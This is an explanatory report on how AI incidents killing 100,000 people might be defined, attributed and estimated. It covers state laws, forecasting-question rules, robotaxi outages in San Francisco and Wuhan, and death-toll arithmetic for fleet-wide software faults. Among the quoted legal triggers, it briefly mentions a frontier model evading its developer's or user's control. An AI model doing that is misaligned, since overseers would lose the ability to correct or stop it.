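# AI incidents on the scale of 100,000 deaths: whether one could happen and who would be responsible

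## What would count as an AI incident that kills 100,000 people?

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) systems are those that people build or deploy for a limited range of tasks, such as driving a car, reading medical scans, balancing a power grid or proposing military targets. Some are small programs trained for one job, and others use the large general models behind chatbots for a single purpose. When such a system contributes to a death, attribution means deciding how much of the harm is due to the system and how much to particular people or organisations.

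Lawmakers, researchers and forecasters have begun to consider AI harm on the scale of 100,000 deaths or more, but they do not share a definition of such an incident. The same 100,000 deaths can all count under one definition and not at all under another, so an estimate of how likely such an incident is means little without a stated definition.

### The people around a driverless taxi

The developer of an AI system is the person or organisation that builds or trains it. The operator, which some laws call the "deployer", puts the system to use and should supervise it. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, is both, because it wrote the driving software and runs the service. If a taxi company instead bought its software from a supplier, the supplier would be the developer and the taxi company would be the operator, and each would have reason to blame the other after a crash.

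These cars get little human supervision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) lists a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. These agents do not watch the cars as they drive. When a car meets a confusing situation, it sends a request, an agent replies with advice, and the software can use or reject that advice. In a March 2026 report on seven American driverless-vehicle companies, Senator Markey's office called this role "important and little-understood" and argued that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than a car with a human backup.

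The last two parties in the chain are the regulator and the victim. The regulator is a public agency that permits the service and can restrict it. The victim may be a passenger, or a pedestrian who never agreed to take part.

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and kills a cyclist. The developer trained the software that missed the light. The operator chose to run cars on that street in that weather, a remote agent may have sent bad advice a moment earlier, and an agency licensed the service. The cyclist might have lived if any one of them had acted differently.

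The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms, and its editors have to sort such cases every week. Their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the parties broadly. "Developer" includes whoever supplied the technology, and "deployer" includes whoever selected, authorised or ran it. "AI system" can also cover the human operators and office routines around the software. This is realistic about how harm happens, but it makes attribution harder. If the remote agent is part of the system, then saying that the system caused the harm no longer tells us whether the machine or the person did.

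### Definitions and legal thresholds

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A death makes the incident a serious one. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard. (The AI Incident Database, by contrast, files near misses as incidents.)

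"Use" in this definition includes deliberate misuse and uses the developer never intended, so an incident can count even if the software did not malfunction.

The most severe category on the OECD scale is the AI disaster, a serious incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may exceed its own ability to cope. Perset and Aranda took this wording from United Nations and Red Cross definitions of a disaster, and they set no minimum number of deaths. An incident that killed 100,000 people in one city in one week would clearly qualify, but the same number of deaths across a continent over ten years might not, because hospitals and undertakers would be able to handle them and most people would not notice.

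Two American state laws set numerical thresholds, both far below 100,000 deaths. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA). An earlier text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature has since replaced that text, and the current definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),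 follows California's almost word for word, including the figure of more than 50 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A toll of 100,000 is 2,000 times the figure in these laws, yet most narrow systems could reach it without meeting the legal definition. Both laws cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also have done one of three things:

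- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary driving software is not a general-purpose model. A hospital tool might well run on one, but a wrong dose that a doctor approves does not fit anything on the list. Both states also exclude lawful federal government activity, which rules out most military use.

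Non-legal definitions of "catastrophe" require many more deaths. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses more than 1 million deaths as one example of catastrophic harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, sets the threshold for a "major harm event" at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and for a catastrophe at the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. An incident that kills 100,000 people falls between the survey's two thresholds.

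### Four choices behind any count

A single software fault can cause thousands of separate crashes, and sources differ on whether these count as one incident. Under the OECD definition they can, and Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. California's law requires a single incident but doesn't define how far one extends. The AI Incident Database treats an event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as an earlier one as a "variant", which is a distinct incident, although editors may also keep a record for a whole campaign. A search of the database for an incident with 100,000 deaths could therefore miss one whose deaths were spread across many records.

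Killing 100,000 people within three days would take more than 33,000 deaths a day, which only a sudden physical disaster could cause. Spread over a year, the same toll is 274 deaths a day, and over five years it is about 55. At the five-year rate, people in a large population might not notice the deaths without statistics.

**Gross or net deaths.** Gross deaths are all the deaths a system causes. Net deaths are the deaths with the system minus those that would have occurred without it. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars kills 100,000 people over twenty years, on roads where human drivers would have killed 300,000. The fleet meets the 100,000-death threshold by the gross count, even though it has saved 200,000 lives on net. Few published rules address this distinction. In medicine, even the gross count is hard to define, because many of the patients would have died of their illness anyway.

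**Main cause or necessary cause.** Atherton and McGregor use a loose test, counting an AI system as implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it, even if the system was neither the sole nor the dominant cause. The California and New York laws use the phrase "materially contribute", which appears somewhat stricter, since a necessary part can still be trivial. Most forecasting questions go further and require AI to be the main cause. This choice probably affects the number of deaths counted more than the other three do, because in almost every realistic case a human also did something necessary.

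### How forecasters separate the system from its operator

Users of forecasting websites estimate the probability of future events, and each question needs written criteria for what counts as a yes. Question writers have had to decide how to divide fault between the AI and its operator, and they have done so in quite different ways.

In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published about thirty forecasting questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). One concerns how many thousand deaths an AI system, meaning a system that acts without human input, will cause within three days. A user copied this question to the prediction market Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. AI must be the primary cause, which Carlini explained as being legally or morally at fault. Deaths from self-driving cars count if the car is at fault. Deaths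 from a bridge collapse count if an AI system designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design. If an engineer uses an AI system known to be fallible, then reviews and signs off the design, the engineer is responsible for the failure.

Carlini's line is appealing because a signature is easy to check. It also matches a common intuition about tools. In the Manifold comments on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a user suggested that a chatbot might have written the bug behind a large computer outage. The question's creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted, and remarked that nobody blames AI for bugs that come through autocomplete. But a signature shifts the whole death toll from the AI to the signer, however little the signer could have seen. It treats a clerk with ten seconds to approve a recommendation the same as an engineer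 with a month to check a bridge.

Manifold also hosts a series of questions on AI disasters before 2040, with thresholds from 100 deaths to a billion, including 100,000. The rules appear in *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*. AI must be the main cause, and it must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. Deaths from one source add up over time, so a single glitch that kills people for months counts as one disaster. Deaths do not count if the AI correctly followed orders from a human with the authority to give them.

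A commenter tested those rules with a hard case in which a laboratory uses AI to design a biological weapon and the weapon starts a pandemic. The question's author had not decided whether this would count as an AI disaster. A clear human blunder or a poor safety record at the laboratory would weigh against counting it, and a large contribution by AI to the weapon's infectiousness would weigh in favour. This approach treats AI's responsibility as a matter of degree, which is closer to how investigators reason than Carlini's signature is, but a yes-or-no question cannot record how responsible AI was.

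Another market takes its definition of "loss of life" from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires a government, court, accident investigator or major news organisation to report that a deployed AI system was a primary cause. Deaths still count if humans share the responsibility, but not if the finding blames only human error or non-AI equipment. Deaths from AI advice can count if people followed the advice and investigators cite it as a main cause. Slow, diffuse harm counts only if an investigation ties a specific toll to a specific system. The total does not subtract lives that AI saved. In reply to a user, the market's creator confirmed that a self-driving fleet that killed 1,000 people over the years would qualify even if it were safer than human drivers.

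Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, has a question with a narrower scope, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The AI system must behave unexpectedly. Harm does not qualify if a human ordered it or if it resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly. A strict reading of the negligence exclusion could rule out nearly every large accident, because investigators can usually find someone who should have monitored the system more closely.

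Other forecasting questions define AI incidents differently. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes harm if the operators knew of the risk and ignored it, so a company's recklessness would lower the AI death toll. It also adds together deaths from unrelated systems within 365 days, which the 100,000-death series does not allow. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excludes errors by operators, pilots, drivers and users but includes misuse. One user objected that no incident would ever meet such a strict standard of attribution.

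### Three invented cases

The following cases are inventions, and each has a toll of 100,000 by assumption.

*The car update.* A company sends a software update to every driverless car in its fleet. The next day, the cars fail to brake for people when the sun is low, and 100,000 people die before the company halts the fleet. Its engineers tested the update in the usual way but missed the fault.

Suppose hospitals in several countries use a program that proposes doses of a common heart drug. The doses are slightly too high for patients with weak kidneys. A doctor approves every dose. Over five years, 100,000 more patients die than past rates would predict, and a later inquiry traces the extra deaths to the program.

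An air force tells a targeting system to list sites that enemy troops are using. The system correctly lists a dam. A commander approves the target, aircraft bomb the dam, and the flood kills 100,000 people within a day.

The table applies each rule's tests of cause and time to these cases. It leaves out deadlines, and also death thresholds, which all three death tolls would meet.

| Rule | Car update | Dosing tool | Air strike |
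|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition (Perset and Aranda) | Counts, as a disaster | Counts as a serious incident; doubtful as a disaster, since the deaths are spread over years | Counts, as a disaster |
| AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | Counts | Counts | Counts if the air force would probably not have chosen the dam without the system |
| California's SB 53 (AGORA) | Does not count: not a frontier model | Does not count: none of the listed conduct | Does not count: a human authorised it |
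| Carlini's question (Manifold) | Counts | Does not count: too slow, and doctors signed off | Does not count: the commander signed off |
| 100,000-death series (Manifold) | Counts | Unclear: one source, but doctors share the error | Does not count: the system followed authorised orders |
| Market based on the MIT definition (Manifold) | Counts, unless the findings blame human error alone | Counts if the inquiry names the tool as a primary cause | Counts if an official finding names the system's proposal as a primary cause |
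| AI malfunction question (Metaculus) | Counts, unless the testing was negligent | Doubtful: approval without a proper check may be negligence | Does not count: nothing malfunctioned |

The car update qualifies under almost every definition, because no human stood between the software and the victims. It clearly fails only under the law with the lowest death threshold. Its status is less clear under the $1 billion question on Manifold, which does not add up damage from multiple incidents. A lawyer could argue either that the whole update was one incident or that each crash was a separate one.

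Under Carlini's rule, the doctors' sign-off clears the dosing tool. If the hospitals removed the approval step and let the program set doses directly, the same patients would die of the same doses, but only the three-day window would still exclude their deaths from the count. A hospital can therefore make its software's safety record look better by adding an approval step.

The rules differ most on the air strike, and a small change in the facts could change how they classify it. If the system had listed the dam by mistake, with no enemy troops there, the exclusion for correctly followed orders would no longer clearly apply. On Metaculus, the case would then involve a malfunction, but also a commander who perhaps should have checked the target. In the $1 billion question, a strike by AI-led weapons qualifies only if its operators did not intend it, and this commander intended to hit the dam.

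Rules that require AI to be the main cause settle attribution before anyone has looked at the evidence. They exclude deaths that followed a doctor's approval or a commander's order, regardless of how much that person could have known or prevented. Wider rules risk including too much. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. If they are right, a rule that requires only AI involvement will eventually include almost any disaster. A workable compromise is to count gross deaths that share one source and probably would not have happened without the AI system, state the time window each time, and leave blame out of the count. All three invented cases then qualify, provided that the air force would not have picked the dam without AI, and people can still argue from the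 facts about how to divide responsibility between the system, doctor, company and commander.

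## Could one failure in driverless cars kill 100,000 people?

No driverless taxi fleet today is large enough for a single fault to kill 100,000 people, because the biggest have a few thousand cars. For the car update imagined above to kill that many, something like 100 million vehicles would need to be running the same software. Even then, the toll would depend heavily on how quickly someone stopped them and how deadly each crash was.

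### How one fault reaches a whole fleet

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes many copies of a system fail at the same time. Human drivers seldom fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening, and the breakdowns are independent. On average one taxi breaks down, and the chance of 100 or more breakdowns is less than 1 in 10^150. But if all 1,000 taxis need the same server to run, that chance is at least as high as the chance that the server fails.

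Driverless taxis depend on several such shared parts. The cars in a fleet run the same driving software, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. The company changes that software through over-the-air updates, which the cars download without visiting a garage. *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the American consumer group Consumer Watchdog, gives examples from ordinary cars. In 2018 a Chrysler update disabled the screens in some cars, which also disabled the heating and the rear-view camera. The same year, a Tesla update shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by nearly 20 feet, about a week after the magazine Consumer Reports had criticised the brakes. That was an improvement, but it shows that a remote update can change how a car brakes.

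A wrong map affects every car that loads it. Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, suspended operations in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Fleets also rely on a central cloud service for routing, navigation and remote help, according to the newsletter Tech Brew's coverage of a later Apollo Go failure. Cars in a fleet also share a pool of remote staff, who can help only a limited number of cars at once.

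### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including the traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote agent that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests caused a backlog.

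In a hypothetical case, 70 agents each settle one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are standing at intersections waiting for an answer. In the actual incident, the mobile network was also down, according to Tech Brew, which would have made the delays worse.

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in the blackout area, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the stops lasted two minutes or more. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some stopped more than once. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in some accounts is the number of stops, not cars.

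At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, according to a summary of a city hearing written by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Waymo suspended the service and resumed it on Sunday evening. Waymo's remedy was to update the whole fleet with information about power cuts, so that the cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively".

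Although nothing in the cars had broken, the cautious rule each one followed failed because hundreds of cars applied it at once and relied on the same few dozen people. The rule had worked in smaller outages.

### Wuhan, March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage seems to have begun in Baidu's own systems. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across the city and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so perhaps one in ten stopped.

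The cars stopped without pulling over, some in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. One passenger told reporters that the screen displayed a promise of help within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. There were some collisions, but police reported no injuries. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the whole evening as one incident, which suggests that its editors would also treat a sudden fatal fault across a fleet as a single incident.

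Police called the cause a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check, which would make the stop a deliberate precaution. Press reports describe a fault in the cloud system. Both explanations could be true, since losing the cloud connection might have triggered the check.

In response, China's regulators stopped issuing new permits for cars that need no human to intervene. The freeze prevented companies from adding cars, starting tests or moving into new cities, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, told local governments to review their own programmes and tighten safety monitoring. Baidu's Wuhan service stopped altogether.

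The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), again citing unnamed sources, reported that the review finished in late June and that some cities had resumed issuing permits by late July. One of the first permits went to Momenta, another driverless-car company, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by early August people could book rides in three outlying districts.

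Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but no official finding on the cause has appeared. In July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or what it had changed. Without knowing the cause, outsiders cannot judge whether a similar fault could have left the cars moving.

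### Stopping and driving dangerously

Both mass failures made cars stop. A stopped car can still cause deaths if another vehicle hits it or if it delays an ambulance. In *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017) simulated a multi-lane road on which a share of the cars suddenly and permanently stops. Traffic flow fell substantially once disabled cars made up more than 10 to 20% of the total. When half the cars were disabled, peak flow dropped by nearly 60%, and traffic on busier roads stopped completely. Disabled cars block the road when they happen to line up across every lane.

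Even so, a jam would probably end before it killed 100,000 people. About 8,000 people die in the United States on an ordinary day, from all causes. A nationwide jam that doubled that number would have to last more than twelve days to cause 100,000 extra deaths, and crews would presumably have towed most of the cars by then.

A fault that makes driverless cars drive wrongly is far more dangerous than one that makes them freeze, and a mild version has already occurred. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones where they should not have been, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the department called the cars an "imminent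 hazard". Every car with the same software may have had the same weakness.

### How many cars would it take?

A rough estimate of the deaths from one dangerous fault multiplies four numbers:

D = N × m × f × k

N is the number of vehicles that share the fault, and m is the share of them moving fast when it takes effect. Of those, f is the share that fail badly enough to crash before somebody halts the fleet. Finally, k is the number of deaths per failing vehicle, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

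If all of Waymo's 3,000 or so cars crashed while moving fast, and each crash killed two people, 6,000 people would die. To reach 100,000 deaths, each car would have to kill about 33 people. Baidu and its Chinese rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each have more than 1,000 cars, but each company has its own system. Even 10,000 cars on shared software would kill 20,000 people under the same extreme assumptions. With more moderate assumptions (10% of the cars are moving fast, 20% of those fail, and one person dies for every 20 failures), a single fault in Waymo's fleet would kill three people.

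With 100 million cars, the same moderate values give 100,000 deaths. Ten million cars are moving fast, two million of those fail, and each failure causes an average of 0.05 deaths.

A fleet of 100 million driverless cars would be more than 30,000 times the size of Waymo's. It would equal nearly six years of new-car sales in the United States, at the 17 million a year that Consumer Watchdog gives. No American carmaker had as much as 20% of that market in 2019, so a fleet this large would probably need one software supplier that many carmakers use, or one company that sells all over the world. Neither is close today, but suppliers already work across brands. Consumer Watchdog lists operating systems that a dozen makers share. After researchers took remote control of a Jeep in 2015, its manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

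The 10% for m is a little high for any one moment. Consumer Watchdog puts the peak of American traffic at about 19 million vehicles, or 7% of the country's fleet, and not all of those are moving fast. But a driverless taxi spends more of its day on the road than a private car does, and a fault that lasts for hours also affects cars that were parked when it began. Rush hour comes at different times around the world, which lowers m for a worldwide fleet if the fault is sudden but hardly matters if it is long.

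The value of k is harder to defend, and the only detailed public estimate on the subject used a much lower one.

### Consumer Watchdog's 3,000 deaths

Consumer Watchdog wrote that hackers who attacked a fleet of internet-connected cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, as many as died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. This estimate helps show how many people an AI fault could kill, since a crash caused by a bad update can be as deadly as one caused by a hacker. It does not show how likely such a fault is, because it describes a deliberate attack on cars with human drivers.

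The derivation, near the end of the report, assumes that the attack reaches 80% of the vulnerable cars, that 7% of these are on the road, and that 80% of those crash. It then applies the American average of one death per 200 accidents, which gives one death per 4,500 vulnerable cars. A large carmaker sells around three million cars in the United States each year, so an attack on one model year would kill about 670 people.

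The published figure is more than four times higher. Consumer Watchdog argued that attackers would try to make the crashes deadly and that emergency services could be overwhelmed, so it was "reasonable to assume" that the rate might rise to one death per 1,000 cars, or 3,000 deaths among three million cars. At that rate, about one crash in 45 would have to be fatal, instead of one in 200. No data support the increase, and the comparison with 2001 depends entirely on it.

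Some increase seems right, because the average of one in 200 includes many slow collisions in car parks and queues, and a car that fails at motorway speed is more dangerous. The estimate could also be too high, since it counts each affected car as a separate accident, although two affected cars may hit each other. That would seldom happen with three million affected cars on the road among some 270 million, but with 100 million it would happen often, and the toll would be lower than simple multiplication suggests.

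The table puts these estimates and the fleet examples into the same formula. For Consumer Watchdog's estimate, f combines the share of cars the attack reaches with the share that crash.

| Case | N | m | f | k | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fleet, worst values | 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 6,000 |
| Waymo's fleet, moderate values | 3,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.05 | 3 |
| Consumer Watchdog, average crashes | 3 million | 7% | 64% | 0.005 | about 670 |
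| Consumer Watchdog, published figure | 3 million | 7% | 64% | 0.022 | about 3,000 |
| Future fleet, average crashes | 100 million | 10% | 20% | 0.005 | 10,000 |
| Future fleet, Consumer Watchdog's raised rate | 100 million | 10% | 20% | 0.022 | about 45,000 |
| Future fleet, moderate values | 100 million | 10% | 20% | 0.05 | 100,000 |

So a toll of 100,000 requires crashes ten times as deadly as the American average, and more than twice as deadly as Consumer Watchdog assumed for a malicious attack. At the average rate, 20 million cars would have to crash, slightly more than are on American roads at the busiest moment of the day. A toll of 10,000 to 50,000 looks like a better central guess for a fault of this size, with 100,000 towards the upper end. But if every fast-moving car failed within seconds, f would be 100% and the toll in the last row would rise to 500,000.

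### Cars with driver assistance

Far more cars have driver assistance, which steers or brakes while a human stays in charge, than have no driver. FintecDaily cites a market-research figure of 26 million "autonomous" passenger cars sold in China in 2025. That figure can only be right if it includes cars with basic driver assistance, because China has only thousands of driverless taxis. If it is roughly right, four years of Chinese sales at that rate would put about 100 million assisted cars on the road, although they would come from many makers and run different software.

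For these cars, the formula also needs the share with the function switched on and the share of drivers who fail to correct the mistake in time. With 100 million cars again, if 10% are moving fast, one in ten has the function on, 20% of the active systems fail, and one driver in four reacts too late, the toll is 2,500 at 0.05 deaths per failure. These values are guesses, but the two added factors clearly lower the toll. An attentive driver is a safeguard that no software update can remove, and a driver who has just had a fright can also switch the function off.

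Automatic emergency braking is an exception, because it normally stays on and acts too quickly for the driver to override it. If a faulty update made 20% of the fast-moving cars brake hard for no reason, drivers could do little to prevent crashes. Most of these would be rear-end collisions, so the average rate of one death in 200 crashes may be more accurate, which gives 10,000 deaths. A fault that disabled the brakes entirely would be worse, because the driver couldn't brake either.

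### What could halt the fleet in time

A company can do more about f than about the other three numbers. f would reach the 20% in the example if 1% of the fast-moving cars failed each minute and the company took 20 minutes to stop the rest. If the company stopped them after two minutes, f would be 2% and the death toll would fall from 100,000 to 10,000.

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first. If 1% of the 100 million cars got the faulty version and engineers noticed the crashes before releasing it further, about 1,000 people would die. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but a fault that appears only in low winter sun could pass through every stage of a summer rollout and then affect the whole fleet in December. Staging also protects only against changes that a company chooses to stage, and a map correction or a change on a cloud server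 may reach every car at once. The United States had no federal law on driverless-car safety in May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*), so companies there largely decide how fast to release updates.

A second, simpler braking system would help with this kind of hidden fault, but only if it is fully independent of the main system. If both use the same camera, low sun blinds both, and if both take updates through the same channel, one bad download can disable both. Consumer Watchdog wanted carmakers to physically separate the internet connection from the parts that control movement. That would protect the brakes from remote interference, but it would also stop companies from repairing them remotely.

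Engineers also design driverless cars to pull over when something goes wrong. In Wuhan, the cars stopped in live lanes instead, and it isn't clear why. Pulling over requires working sensors, a usable map and a gap in the traffic, and a serious fault may remove any of these. A more serious problem is that a car may not detect its own mistake. If it classifies a closed lane as open, no error triggers a stop, so it continues at full speed.

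That leaves a halt ordered from outside, but someone must first notice the pattern. For the first few minutes, crashes scattered over hundreds of cities would look like ordinary crashes, and the people who saw them would need to reach the company. In San Francisco, that took one dispatcher 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The company must then be willing to act. Waymo did not immediately cancel trips during the blackout, partly so that riders could reach their destinations, and power returned later than the power company had forecast.

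Once a company has decided, it can withdraw a function across its whole fleet. After the California ban, Waymo paused freeway driving in all five American areas where it had offered it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). But the cars have to receive the order, and a cloud failure could cut them off when they most need it. Engineers can get around this by making each car stop by itself when it loses contact, but then any cloud failure will stop the whole fleet in traffic, which may be what happened on a small scale in Wuhan.

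## Could small errors in everyday use add up to 100,000 deaths?

A product that never causes a mass accident can still kill 100,000 people if enough people use it for long enough. The expected toll is the product of three numbers:

deaths = people exposed × added risk per person per year × years until someone notices and stops the harm

If a product used by 100 million people causes one extra death per 1,000 users each year, it kills 100,000 people in a year. With a tenth of the users or a tenth of the risk, reaching that total takes ten years.

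People close to the victims would hardly notice a risk of this size. About nine in every 1,000 Americans die each year. A doctor whose 1,000 patients were all users would see ten deaths in an average year instead of nine, and chance alone changes the number by more than that. The increase would be easier to see in national statistics. If all 100 million users lived in the United States, the country's roughly 3.1 million yearly deaths would rise by about 3%. But if the same toll built up over ten years, the yearly rise would be about 0.3%, which a bad flu season could easily hide.

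### A fleet that is safer than human drivers

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. If automated cars did all the driving and cut deaths by 80%, about 7,300 people would still die each year. Those deaths would add up to 100,000 after 13.6 years, while the cars would have prevented about 400,000. If the cars cut deaths by 95%, the total would take 55 years to reach 100,000, and they would have prevented 1.9 million deaths.

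These calculations assume a constant human death rate, but the rate has been falling. The last quarter of 2025 was the fifteenth in a row with fewer road deaths than a year earlier. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that deaths fell another 2.5% in the first half of 2026, to 16,750. If human driving keeps getting safer, automation will save fewer lives than these calculations suggest.

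Extra driving would also reduce the benefit. Waymo argues that its cars could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The threshold would be higher if its cars replaced all human driving. With a fifth of the human crash rate, they would have to drive five times as far as people do now before crashes went up.

The 80% is an assumption about deaths, though, and the evidence for it is mostly about injuries. Waymo's latest results cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company found 82% fewer crashes with any injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The 95% figure is based on very few crashes, since it implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers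 would have had 58.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because its cars have not driven far enough for one. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. An 80% lower rate would produce about 0.6. Either rate could easily result in a single death, so the number of deaths is not yet enough to tell the two rates apart. Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself and they cover one city's past crashes.

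The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, which California closed to the cars in November, and it pools every version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions. A fleet can build up an excellent record over five years and then receive a bad update.

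Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American institute that insurers fund, puts the reduction at 68% for crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers first discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not real crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). They also relied on Waymo's own mileage data. No other major driverless taxi company volunteers such data, so nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's rivals.

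An average measured among human drivers also does not directly apply to roads without them. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. The data include crashes that the other driver caused, some of which would presumably disappear if every car were automated. But full automation would also expose the roads to fleet-wide faults that cannot be detected from a few thousand taxis.

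### When a running total is an incident

The creator of Manifold's market on 1,000 deaths agreed to count the cumulative deaths from a self-driving fleet, even if it were safer than human drivers. Taken literally, that rule would eventually make every widely used technology count as a disaster. Cars 1,000 times safer than today's would still kill about 37 Americans a year, which would add up to 100,000 deaths in roughly 2,700 years.

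A better test is whether one correction would have prevented the deaths. A cyclist killed in Phoenix and a passenger killed in Atlanta ten years later belong to the same incident if both died because the software misjudges wet roads, since a single repair could have saved both. Sharing only a brand of software is not enough. By this test, most of the 7,300 yearly deaths in the example would be separate incidents. A hidden fault that caused a tenth of them would take more than 130 years to kill 100,000 people in the United States. American driverless cars could plausibly cause 100,000 gross deaths in a few decades, but a single fault is unlikely to cause that many gradually.

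The deaths would still matter, however good the net figure is. Some of the 7,300 people killed would have survived if a human had been driving. Supporters of early deployment reply that delay also causes deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Reimer wants a higher bar, and told Sataua that for the fleets to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". The two positions are partly about different things, since RAND modelled total harm and Reimer was talking about what the public will accept.

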